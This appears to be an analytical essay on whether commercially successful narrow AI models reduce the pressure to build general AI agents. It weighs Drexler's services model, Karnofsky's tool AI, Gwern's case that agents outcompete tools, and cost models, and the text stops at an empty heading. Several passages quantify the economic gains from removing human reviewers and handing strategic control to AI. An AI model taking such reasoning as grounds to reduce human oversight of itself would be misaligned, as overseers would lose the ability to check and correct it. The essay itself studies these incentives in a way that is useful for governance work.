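# Whether profitable narrow AI models reduce the commercial pressure to build general AI agents

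## What the question asks and what would count as evidence

Commercial artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from models that do a single job, such as ranking advertisements, to systems that complete many kinds of office work with little supervision. Many people who work on AI safety worry most about the broad, independent systems, which they call general agents. Some of them want companies to build powerful but limited tools instead. They often hope that if specialized models meet most of what businesses need, general agents will bring in little extra money and companies will have little reason to build them. Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as many task-focused services has encouraged this line of thought. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also favors tools, but he expects the profit motive to push companies toward general agents, so he wants governments to cap computing power.

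It is still an open question how strong that motive is. The research group AI Impacts has a wiki page on it, *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, but the page is still a stub. Its only substantive claim is that systems that seek to satisfy preferences will probably often be more commercially desirable than tools.

### The terms

Developers build or tune a narrow model for one task or domain. An email spam filter, for example, only sorts messages. A general-purpose model performs many unrelated tasks, such as a chatbot that can draft a complaint to a landlord, explain a blood test and repair a spreadsheet formula.

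A large AI model can still be narrow. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the amount of computation used in training as a rough indicator of generality. But as the law firm Freshfields explains, a model that can only transcribe speech or sharpen images does not count as general-purpose, even if its training exceeds the computation threshold. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) offers a more useful test, counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. By that test, a very complicated system can still be specialized, just as a large organization can keep accounts and hire staff but provide only one service to its customers.

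A general-purpose model that a company has fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of data) for one job, such as pulling dates out of contracts, is hard to classify. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) still classes such a model as general-purpose, which makes sense for a regulator. For a question about demand, it makes more sense to call the model narrow because it does one job for its buyer, although somebody had to train the general model first.

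An AI agent plans and takes many steps toward a goal with little human input. For example, an agent asked to arrange a trip to Lisbon might book the flights and hotel itself. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, and the big developers stress different things. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a more demanding definition, under which an agent must plan, take several steps with uncertain outcomes, act on its surroundings, and work with little or no human oversight. A general agent does all of this across many kinds of work.

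Commercial pressure is the profit a company expects from building general agents and the loss it expects if only its rivals build them. Banks had both incentives to build phone apps. An app cut the cost of serving customers, and a bank without one could expect to lose customers to rivals that had one.

### Autonomy without generality, and the reverse

An AI system's autonomy, meaning how far it can act without human direction, is separate from its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do. The distinction matters here because buyers may want one without the other. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate each property on its own scale from 0 to 5. They give Waymo's self-driving cars a 4 for autonomy, because the cars handle real streets without a human driver, and a 2 for generality, because driving is one bundle of related tasks.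 The 2022 chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. It could translate, give advice and write code, but a person had to start each task and check the result.

Narrow, autonomous AI is already a real business. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that the service operated in 14 cities in September 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the state regulator's data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month. Passengers paid for a car that drives itself and did not need it to do other kinds of work, such as reviewing a lease. So growing sales of autonomous systems are not by themselves evidence of demand for general agents.

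General-purpose chatbots give less support to the hope that profitable narrow models will reduce the pressure to build general agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later chatbot model with tools such as browser control, the same as ChatGPT-3.5 for generality but higher for autonomy, with a 3 on both. They also point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and environment its developers connect it to. A company that sells a general chatbot has therefore already done much of the work of building a general agent, and much more of it than a company that sells taxi rides.

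### Residual value

Whether a buyer pays for a general agent depends on its residual value, which is the value it would add for someone who already uses the best available narrow models. If narrow models earned a trillion dollars a year, that would prove them useful but leave open whether anyone would also pay for a general agent.

Suppose a firm has $100 million a year of work that AI could automate, and a developer offers it a general agent for $10 million a year. Assume that the agent can do whatever the firm's narrow models can't, and that the firm keeps those models either way. If the narrow models cover 70% of the work, $30 million of it remains, so the firm buys the agent and comes out $20 million ahead. If they cover 95%, only $5 million remains, and the firm declines. The break-even point is 90%. Narrow models do most of the work in both cases, so their share alone doesn't show whether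 the firm would buy the agent.

An agent may also create value that comes only from joining tasks together. Suppose employees carry each narrow model's output to the next model, check it and reformat it, and an agent running the whole sequence would save a further $8 million a year. At 95% coverage, the agent would then be worth $13 million to the firm, which would now buy it.

| Narrow models cover | Work left over | Gain from joining tasks | Residual value | Decision at a price of $10 million |
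|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $30 million | none | $30 million | Buys |
| 95% | $5 million | none | $5 million | Declines |
| 95% | $5 million | $8 million | $13 million | Buys |

In general, the firm buys the agent when (1 − *c*) × *V* + *J* is greater than *P*, where *c* is the share of the automatable work that narrow models cover, *V* is the value of all that work, *J* is the gain from joining tasks and *P* is the agent's price. If *J* alone exceeded *P*, the firm would buy the agent even if narrow models covered all the work.

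There are decent reasons to think *J* is more than a bookkeeping device. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, using the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI performs the three middle steps one at a time, a person has to check three outputs. If AI runs them as a chain, the person checks only the report, and in the model that check takes the same effort however many steps came before it. The only drawback of a longer chain in the model is that it is less reliable.

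However, a chain of AI steps can be much less reliable than each step alone. If three independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, all three succeed about 86% of the time. If each succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only about 51% of the time. The model therefore predicts sudden shifts. Better AI may change little until long chains become reliable enough that the firm reorganizes its work around them. If so, weak demand for agents in one year is poor evidence about demand the next year.

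Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in practice, using documented business processes and lists of the tasks in each occupation. The steps that people hand to AI are adjacent far more often than chance would predict, and similar steps are more likely to go to AI in workflows where the neighboring steps do too. This pattern fits the theory, but it does not show that the buyer needs one general system. Ordinary software can pass the output of one narrow model to another, and a firm that repeats the same sequence every day can have an engineer build that link once. *J* should therefore include only the joining that such a pipeline cannot do, typically because the steps differ from case to case. If a pipeline captured half of the $8 million in the example, residual value would fall to $9 million and the firm would decline again.

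The value of the leftover work is also harder to estimate than the example suggests. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a firm's output as the product of the quality of its tasks, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest. In this model, automating some tasks lets workers concentrate on the others and raises the value of the remaining bottlenecks. The last 5% of the work may therefore be worth much more than 5% of the total, in which case good narrow models can raise the value of an agent that can do it.

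Two other simplifications in the example favor the narrow models. First, it leaves out what the firm pays for them. If their licenses cost $6 million a year and the agent could do their work equally well, the firm could cancel them, raising the agent's value from $5 million to $11 million. Second, the example fixes the agent's price, which the seller can change. A thousand firms that each refuse to pay $10 million might each pay $4 million. That $4 billion a year would give a developer a strong reason to build the agent, provided that running it costs less, even if its residual value to each firm is small.

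### How narrow success could change the pressure

The success of narrow models could affect the pressure in at least five ways, and several of them could operate at once.

1. Narrow models can replace demand for agents. A clinic whose transcription model already writes up every consultation has one reason fewer to pay for a system that would do this among other things.
2. They can lose to general-purpose models. The developer of a general model spreads one training bill over thousands of tasks, and may undercut a specialist without ever having aimed at the specialist's market.
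3. Their profits can pay for general research. A company that earns well from ranking advertisements can afford to spend years on a general agent before it has any customers.
4. They can become components that make agents more useful. An agent that can call on a good route planner or a protein-structure predictor is worth more than the same agent without them.
5. They can matter little, because a company that expects its rivals to build general agents may build its own whatever it earns from narrow ones.

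Only lost demand for agents clearly supports the hope that profitable narrow models reduce the pressure to build general agents. Another version of the hope concerns suppliers. It goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow, and Shapiro (2012) revisits it in *Competition and Innovation*. A firm that already sells a product gains less from inventing a better one, since many of the new sales only replace its old sales. *Big firms have different incentives* describes this "replacement effect" as a force that pushes large firms away from new products. By that reasoning, a company that makes large profits from narrow models should have less incentive to build general agents.

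But this reasoning depends on the old sales being safe. Once a rival seems likely to launch the replacement, the company expects to lose those sales anyway and has no reason to hold back. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the stronger claim that competition between AI labs and between countries is selecting for more agentic and more autonomous systems. If that is right, profits from narrow models would slow a company's work on general agents only where it felt secure from its competitors.

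### Three signs of pressure

The most direct evidence would come from buyers who already use the best narrow models for their work and are then offered a general agent. The most they would pay for the agent is its residual value. Companies seldom publish such decisions, so arguments about commercial pressure rely on customer spending, investment and product strategy.

Customer spending is useful evidence because it records real payments, but the price of a model can be far below the value of its work. A narrow model that does $70 million of work for a $1 million fee appears in the accounts as $1 million. If competition halves the fee, the market for narrow models seems to shrink even though they do the same work. The supplier's identity also doesn't reliably show whether a customer is paying for narrow or general use. A firm may pay a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose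 models) a large sum every month and use its model only to sort invoices.

Investment is a more forward-looking measure because it reflects what companies and their backers expect to earn, though those expectations can be wrong. The totals are also hard to divide between narrow models and general agents, because the same data center can rank advertisements and run agents. And a large sum may reflect fear of rivals more than expected sales. That fear is still commercial pressure, but users' satisfaction with narrow models would do little to relieve it.

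Product strategy, meaning what a company releases and where it puts its engineers, is the easiest of the three to observe but perhaps also the easiest to misread. Lassiter and Bent note that "agent" can describe a system that merely calls a tool, one that pursues a multi-step objective independently, or one that adapts its behavior over time, so a company may sell many agents but few general ones. A company's strategy may also reflect its founders' convictions as much as customer demand. Aguirre points out that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the specific goal of building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across nearly all tasks. A lab of that kind could keep building general agents for years while its customers wanted something narrower, as long as its investors were willing to pay.

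## Drexler's services proposal and the reply that agents outcompete tools

A lab's founders may want to build general agents even if its customers don't need them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the most detailed argument that customers would have little use for such agents. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, was responding to a view common among people who worry about AI, that progress will end in one machine that improves itself, forms its own plans and acts on them. He called this machine an "AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent". The term is much more specific than "general agent" in the ordinary commercial sense, and the distinction is important to the argument.

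### Why services might make general agents unnecessary

Drexler argues that buyers value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and for how well it works and how easily they can get it. He grants that curiosity and old ambitions will draw researchers toward humanlike machines, but he thinks economic and military competition are stronger forces, and that they reward whoever delivers the service, whatever kind of system is behind it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of Drexler's report, imagined a superintelligent Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and catches every pun but is still a translation app.

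No single service needs every competence, but breadth matters because demand keeps changing and somebody will always want a service that doesn't exist yet. Drexler proposes automating the development of services. Suppose a port operator wants to predict which containers customs officers will hold. A self-improving agent might teach itself the job. In Drexler's AI services model, the operator describes the job, AI development tools design, build and test a predictor, and the operator receives a finished product that doesn't go on modifying itself. The model's generality comes from its ability to produce new systems, so no single product has to be general.

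An AGI agent would have no head start over this arrangement. To improve itself, it would already have to be very good at AI development, and anyone who owned a system that good could use it to build the services customers wanted. Those services would have separate parts that the owner could test, replace and compare with rival versions. Drexler sees no practical reason to build the same ability into a single opaque agent. He concludes that the incentives to develop AGI agents "appear surprisingly weak", and that such agents would follow the spread of very capable AI.

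Drexler claims that services could eventually cover nearly all the work that AI can automate, so that *c* approaches 100%. He also argues that a complete set of services would include one that coordinates the others behind a single interface. Services would then provide *J*, the gain from joining tasks together, as well, leaving almost no residual value for an AGI agent.

That coordinating service is where Drexler's argument stops supporting the hope that narrow models will reduce the commercial pressure to build general agents. A system that could take a vague request, pick the right specialists, arrange their work across accounting, law and shipping, and deliver the finished job would be a general agent to the buyer, even if it never rewrote itself and dropped the goal when the job ended. So if Drexler is right, buyers have little reason to want a self-modifying machine with open-ended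 goals, but they may still want general agents in this commercial sense. His own account seems to need one, or something close to it, to capture the gain from joining tasks.

### Who keeps the big decisions

Competition could still push people to hand over control, since a company that waits for human approval might lose to one that doesn't. Drexler responds by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. He expects AI to take direct control of tactical tasks such as missile guidance and financial trading, where speed can decide the outcome. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

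Keeping a person in charge needn't slow decisions down. An executive under pressure can choose by intuition from a short list of good options, and a strategy that people approved in advance can include very fast responses. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which allows an immediate counterstrike. He expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, because handing ever higher-level decisions to AI would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

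This argument is fairly convincing about the very top of an organization, but most work happens further down. A board that approves a plan once a year and leaves the rest to its chief executive has kept its strategic authority. It could keep the same authority if an AI system replaced the chief executive, and the seller of that system would have sold a very general agent. Drexler also states that his prediction depends on people lacking high confidence that AI will consistently choose as they would wish. A long run of good results would increase that confidence.

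### Drexler's qualifications, and what sales can show

Drexler qualified his conclusion heavily. His scheme counts agents with limited tasks, such as self-driving cars, as services. He also wrote that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Services that work together might develop unintended agent-like behavior, and people might deliberately build adaptive systems with open-ended goals. His example of such a goal is making as much money as possible, which complicates the argument that commercial incentives to build general agents are weak.

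He also expected somebody to build AGI agents anyway. He thought AGI would probably arrive "unless actively prevented", because so many people dream of it. Services would make it easier to build, since tools that can develop any AI system can also develop AGI.

Good services could therefore lower both the value of an AGI agent and the cost of building it. Suppose a developer expects an agent to bring in $50 billion and cost $40 billion, for a profit of $10 billion. Services then improve and take over most of what the agent would have done, which cuts its expected revenue to $12 billion. They also do most of the development work, which cuts its cost to $3 billion. The expected profit is now $9 billion, so the developer has almost as much reason to build the agent as before. These figures are invented, and with others the profit would disappear. But if development costs fall as fast as the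 agent's value, the loss of value is not enough to reduce the commercial pressure to build it.

Market evidence can test part of Drexler's proposal by showing whether buyers with good specialized services still pay for broader systems. Customers' contracts and working practices can also show whether people still make the strategic decisions. But sales figures cannot test his claim that a self-modifying, superintelligent agent would add little to a world with comprehensive services, because neither is for sale. A boom in sales of AI agents would not count against Drexler if the agents were doing bounded jobs.

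### Karnofsky's tool AI

An older proposal drew a stricter line, between "tool" and "agent" AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, for neglecting this distinction. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage, which uses Google Maps as its example of a tool. Google Maps plans routes far better than a person can, but it only displays the best route, and the driver can take it or ask for another.

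Karnofsky described both kinds of system as two-step programs. A tool calculates which action would do most to raise some quantity, then summarizes the calculation for a person. An agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action. He argued that programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the steps. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* records that he thought this should be the default picture of how AGI would work.

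A tool in Karnofsky's sense never acts, whereas Drexler's services include self-driving cars. The best-known reply addresses Karnofsky's proposal, and it is a much stronger objection to that proposal than to Drexler's.

### Gwern's economic argument

The reply comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools because they are worth more to their users and become more intelligent. The economic argument is that people rarely want advice for its own sake. An investor wants the profit from a trade more than a good tip about it. A driver who asks for directions wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving, and the use of robotaxis in California seems to support this.

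Then there is the cost of waiting for a person. Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that says how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes up a share *h* of the original time, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the speedup can never exceed 1/*h*. If review takes half the time, perfect automation of the rest only doubles the speed. If review takes a tenth, the limit is ten times. (The law also limits the gain from automating a small step. Removing one that takes 10% of the time raises output by about 11%, slightly more than the 10% that Gwern gives.)

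Consider an insurance claim that takes 40 minutes, 20 for assembling and analyzing the file and 20 for a person's review. As the AI gets faster, the reviewer accounts for more and more of the delay:

| Speed of the analysis | Time with review | Time without review | Speedup from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 22 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 times |
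| 100 times faster | 20.2 minutes | 12 seconds | 101 times |

The first improvement in the AI saves 18 minutes and the next saves less than two, but across both improvements the speedup from removing the reviewer rises from 2 times to 101 times. Better tools therefore strengthen the incentive to remove the person who checks them, and Gwern thinks firms may eventually accept an agent that is inferior in many other ways to avoid the delay.

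How much the delay from human review matters depends on whether anyone is waiting. It is decisive in high-frequency trading, where firms compete over tiny fractions of a second. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital as a result of that pressure. In his account, the firm could not keep many people in its decision loop and stay profitable, so when something went wrong, people struggled to find the fault before the losses mounted. Insurance customers may not care whether an answer takes 12 seconds or 20 minutes. An insurer can also have many people review claims in parallel, or check one claim in twenty, which brings the average review time down to a minute per claim. Wages are harder to avoid than delay. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue, but the insurer still pays for 20 minutes of work per full review.

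Gwern's other economic evidence is that people working with a machine introduce mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players handed over more of the game and added value by choosing among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people have since mostly limited themselves to preparing openings. People who review a machine's output also lose their skills as they come to rely on it, like drivers who follow a navigation app without looking up.

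Chess is a favorable case for this argument because it has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and a lost game harms nobody. Many jobs have none of these features. Still, chess shows that human review can go from improving results to worsening them within about a decade.

But as with the robotaxis, almost all of this evidence is about autonomy rather than generality. Chess programs that can only play chess beat human–machine teams. Gwern also points to YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to account for how each recommendation affects what the viewer does later. The work's lead author called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. But the new system was still just a way of ranking videos, so its success gave YouTube little reason to buy a general agent.

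Gwern does raise generality in a note, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that a modern economy contains far too many kinds of work for anyone to write special software for each, and that some of the jobs would have changed by the time the software was finished. Software that learned new jobs by itself would therefore have a great advantage. Drexler's development services address this problem by producing a new specialist whenever a new job comes up, so the disagreement is about whether that is cheaper than keeping one general system that can already do most of the job. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett criticizes Drexler on this point, arguing that a general model spreads its training cost over many jobs.

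### Gwern's argument from intelligence

Gwern also argues that the ability to act makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which parts of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem or which examples to learn from will get more out of the same resources than one that can't. Gwern finds such choices at nearly every level of machine learning, including the design of the model.

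The benefit can be very large. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a plastic part starts to crack, to within 1% of the possible range. If she tests at random temperatures, she needs about 100 tests. If she instead starts in the middle, discards the half of the range that cannot contain the answer, and repeats, she needs only seven, since 2⁷ is 128. In general, the number of tests for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Real problems are seldom this tidy, but the Go program AlphaGo showed a similar advantage. It learned to play at a professional level from records of human games, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and could try positions that no person had recorded.

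Chai and Railton (2026) accept the general point in *Agency in Humans and AI*, writing that agency can give AI systems and their users capacities that passive systems lack. This leaves open how much agency is needed, and where. A program that selects its own training examples is an agent only in a very limited sense, and in Drexler's scheme it would be part of the development process, so the customer would still receive a fixed product. AlphaGo needed to explore in order to learn Go, but the result was a narrow model.

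Language models complicate the argument that agents outcompete tools, because they gained very broad knowledge mainly by predicting text that people had already written, with no chance to act on anything. Gwern responds that a model trained this way also learns to imitate the agents who wrote the text, an idea he took more seriously after seeing how well the language model GPT-3 could play a role. That would make the distinction between tools and agents less sharp than Karnofsky thought, but it wouldn't show that a system must act to become intelligent. Gwern also concedes that letting systems make so many choices makes them harder to build and can make training much more expensive, but he claims that they end up better and that their advantage probably grows as the problems get harder.

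### Can an agent always do what a tool does?

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent is at least as good as a tool. An agent can decline to act and simply report its answer, so it can do anything a tool can do, and it does better when acting helps.

The proof is mathematically sound. Gwern attaches two conditions to it, both about learning: the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it must look far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments. But the proof compares the best that each system could do, while a buyer pays for what the system actually does, including its mistakes.

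Take a retailer that handles 100,000 refund requests a year. An AI tool recommends a decision on each, and a clerk approves it at a cost of $2, or $200,000 a year. An agent that paid refunds by itself would save that money. Say it costs an extra $20,000 to run and makes 100 more bad decisions a year than the clerk and the tool together. If each bad decision costs $500, the errors come to $50,000 and the retailer is $130,000 better off with the agent. Now suppose that the decisions concern medical claims, and that each bad one costs $5,000 in compensation and legal fees. The errors come to $500,000 and the agent leaves the buyer $320,000 worse off. Put generally, the agent is worth having when

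*H* > *K* + *e* × *L*,

where *H* is the saving from removing the person, *K* is the extra cost of the agent, *e* is the number of additional errors and *L* is the average loss from each, including any legal liability.

Gwern could answer that a good agent would pay the easy claims and pass the rest to the clerk. If only a tenth of the cases went to the clerk, review would cost $20,000 a year and most of the saving would remain. This design is sensible but works only if the agent can tell which cases are hard, which its owner often doubts. An agent with permission to spend money may pay claims it should have passed to the clerk. Removing that permission prevents such losses, which can be worth money to a buyer who doesn't fully trust the system's judgment.

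Gwern accepts that unusual situations, regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger that many systems fail at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents. But he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist, and proposals to limit AI to tools by law assume much the same. He seems right about *H*, since removing human labor will nearly always save something. But the proof doesn't establish whether *H* is large enough, which varies from trade to trade. It also compares an agent with a tool of the same breadth, so it gives a buyer no reason to prefer a general agent to a narrow one that acts by itself.

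### Kokotajlo's prediction and McCluskey's partial defense of Drexler

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who credits Gwern's essay as the main inspiration for his views, goes further than Gwern. He predicts that once developers can make human-level AI agents, those agents will be able to outcompete the teams of people and tools then available in every important contest, including for money, power and knowledge. He also expects some training methods to produce agents even when designers aren't aiming for them, in which case agents would arrive without commercial demand.

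Kokotajlo planned a series of posts to support this prediction but set the project aside unfinished, and he acknowledged writing it quickly. The chess record fits his prediction. But "every" may be too strong, because some contests have rules that favor people, such as a requirement that a licensed professional sign the work. The prediction also applies only once human-level agents exist, so strong sales of tools before then would not refute it. And it compares agents with people using tools, whereas Drexler proposes a group of specialized AI systems, some of which act on their own, and that would be harder to beat.

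Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, has defended Drexler on this ground, with reservations. He reviewed the report in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), and excerpts from his writing chosen by the economist Robin Hanson show that he was only mildly persuaded. McCluskey worried about projects such as curing cancer. Drexler wants people to break such a project into smaller goals and check each one, and McCluskey guessed that this might delay a cure by anything from hours to months compared with an agent that pursued it directly. He couldn't think of a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use an AGI agent, but he found the cancer example unsettlingly close to being such a case.

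McCluskey later returned to the question of incentives through Gwern's trading example. He agreed that people are too slow to approve each trade. But he argued that a firm can do all the learning and make the strategic decisions before it switches the system on, and that the system can simply respond to patterns in numbers, with no aims beyond its next output. A separate process can improve the software between versions. McCluskey expects this approach will usually earn about as much as an AI told to maximize the firm's returns over many years. He also distrusts Gwern's remark that investors really want a money pump, because an investor may not be able to tell a sound one from one that will collapse.

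McCluskey acknowledged limits to his own defense. He took the chess record as a sign that Drexler's arrangement is a stopgap that provides some extra time. He also imagined running a pizza company. With a few hundred employees, the owner can still dictate the recipes and policies, though doing so takes up most of his attention. With thousands, he has to let employees weigh taste against health themselves. If he wants a still bigger empire, he stops managing and invests in companies that pursue profit in their own ways. Because supervision takes attention, people who want to do more will be tempted to give AI systems broader goals. McCluskey guessed that human-level services would arrive between months and a decade before broadly agentic AGI, assuming that the leading developers behave fairly responsibly.

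The pizza company example supports the case for general agents better than the trading desk example does. A narrow system can trade as fast as the desk needs, but it is little help to a pizza company owner who can't specify every job in advance.

### How far the work divides

Whether specialists can replace a general agent depends on how efficiently the work can be divided among separate systems. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, called this the question of task lumpiness. A service is lumpy if it covers a wide set of tasks that separate systems would do much less efficiently. If most work is lumpy, broader systems will outcompete Drexler's specialists.

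Critics of Drexler's report thought that agents would outcompete services. Hanson quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expected services to arrive before AGI agents but thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. Shah pointed to deep learning, where systems that learn a whole task from start to finish have tended to beat systems that engineers assembled from parts. Another critic, Richard Ngo, thought that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that insisting on modules whose roles and connections people can understand would be very uncompetitive. He also thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones would be hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent.

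Hanson replied that size has costs, which is why capitalism didn't end in a few giant firms as Marx and many others expected. Economists have studied when a firm should make something itself and when it should buy it. Making it tends to be better when the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or is hard to write a useful contract for. Otherwise smaller units tend to be more efficient. Hanson thinks people who worry about AI make the same mistake as Marx when they assume that future systems will be huge and have little internal structure.

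His comparison suggests that buyers will prefer specialized systems for jobs that they can describe in a contract and check on delivery, such as translating a manual. They will prefer a broader system for jobs such as running a product launch, where each step depends on the last and nobody can write down the requirements beforehand. Neither kind of system would then be preferred across the whole economy.

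But the analogy with firms is weaker for AI. A company that buys translation from one supplier and bookkeeping from another is dealing with two sets of people, whereas two AI suppliers may be renting the same general-purpose model from the same frontier lab. Drexler made this point in 2023, writing that dividing the labor doesn't mean dividing the competence, and that one large model could fill every role. So even if Hanson is right that work will stay divided, the labs could still earn most of the money from general models.

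### Drexler since 2023

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after large language models had become widely available. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but he acknowledged that a single general technology could provide many different services. That made general agents easier to build than he had thought and weakened his claim that they would be more complex than a collection of services. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable, but he thought people would probably develop them.

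Drexler's proposal that year, which he called the "open agency" model, concerns how to organize the work. For narrow tasks such as driving or playing a board game, he accepts a single agent doing everything. For projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, he would have some AI systems propose plans, others criticize them, and others carry out the chosen plan in steps, each with a budget and a deadline. People would help choose the plan and would revise it as results came in. He argued that merging all these roles into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and would only appear to make things simpler.

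By then, one commenter on *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* thought Karnofsky and his critics were both "fairly wrong", because AI had turned out much more general than the tool camp expected but hardly agentic at all. The claim that AI is hardly agentic no longer holds. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that the labs are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

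By contrast, Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, takes these same products as a sign of growing specialization, in which being a generalist is itself one specialized role. The "agentic" systems now on sale often consist of one model directing several specialized ones. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay available by January 2026, he adds that these systems organize work around tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. He maintains that neither grand nor narrow undertakings require "free-running agents pursuing open-ended objectives", though he allows that people may build them. He describes his essays as an analysis of options, not a forecast.

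Drexler and his critics can each cite the same purchase of an AI system as evidence for their view. Drexler sees a bounded task and a person who chose the plan, while Yudkowsky and Soares see a customer paying for more autonomy. Commercial pressure depends on the range of work that the buyer hands over. If a company gives one system its bookkeeping, contracts and travel arrangements, with little supervision, it has bought a general agent, and the seller earns the same revenue even if specialist models do each part.

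Drexler's recent work is also relevant to the fear of rivals, which can drive a company to build agents regardless of what its customers want. He argues that AI could expand the world's resources so much that fighting over shares becomes less attractive. Suppose the total grows a thousandfold and an actor values each doubling of its resources equally (logarithmic utility). An actor that holds half of the total and keeps that share gains ln(1,000), or about 6.9 units of utility. Raising its share to 90% would add only ln(1.8), or about 0.6. Nearly all of the benefit comes from growth, so a dangerous race for a larger share looks foolish.

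Drexler's argument is mainly about rival powers, and it applies poorly to companies. A shareholder with many investments values extra profit roughly dollar for dollar, so 90% of the enlarged total is still worth 80% more to them than half of it, and the amount at stake is a thousand times larger than today. Growth on that scale might ease rivalry between governments while giving AI companies even more reason to race.

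## Specialist models for finance and law against general-purpose models

In his update to Drexler's model, Matthew Barnett explains why developers would want to base many services on one general model. In his hypothetical example, training a model from scratch for any one task, such as translation, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion. A developer could instead spend $999 billion once on a general model and adapt it to each task for $1 billion. Two tasks would cost $2 trillion with separate models and $1.001 trillion with a shared general model. For a hundred tasks, the totals would be $100 trillion and about $1.1 trillion, respectively.

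More generally, suppose a developer wants to automate *N* tasks. Separate models cost *C* each, for a total of *N* × *C*. A general model has a fixed cost *F* and an adaptation cost *a* for each task, for a total of *F* + *N* × *a*. The general model is cheaper when

*N* > *F* / (*C* − *a*).

With Barnett's figures, the right-hand side is 999/(1,000 − 1), or 1. The two approaches cost the same for one task, and the general model is cheaper from the second task on. The break-even point is this low because Barnett assumes that a model for one task costs as much as general intelligence. If a separate model cost $10 billion, the break-even point would be 999/(10 − 1), or 111 tasks, and a developer who only cared about translation would train a translation model.

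### What running costs change

Inference cost, the cost of running a trained model, grows with use. Barnett thinks it is the main reason for specialized models to exist at all, since a large general model costs more to run than a small one that does a single job. If each task comes up *q* times, and each use costs *g* with the general model and *s* with a specialist, the condition becomes

*N* > *F* / (*C* − *a* − *q*(*g* − *s*)).

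This holds only if the denominator is positive. If the extra running cost, *q*(*g* − *s*), equals or exceeds the saving on training, *C* − *a*, the general model is never cheaper, however many tasks it can do.

Consider a hypothetical example with 100 tasks and invented prices. Each specialist costs $10 million to train from scratch and 0.2 cents per use. The general model costs $500 million to train, $500,000 to adapt to each task and 2 cents per use. Barnett also describes a third option, adapting the general model to a task and then compressing it. In this example, that costs $1 million per task, and the compressed model costs the same per use as the specialist.

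| Uses of each task | Specialists trained from scratch | General model | Compressed versions of the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1,002 million | $570 million | $602 million |
| 250 million | $1,050 million | $1,050 million | $650 million |
| 1 billion | $1,200 million | $2,550 million | $800 million |

At 250 million uses per task, the general model's running costs have cancelled out its savings on training. At a billion uses, it costs more than twice as much as the specialists. The compressed models cost less than both, but developers can't make them without first training a general model. Heavy use can therefore make narrow models the cheapest to run and still give developers a strong reason to build general-purpose models.

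### BloombergGPT

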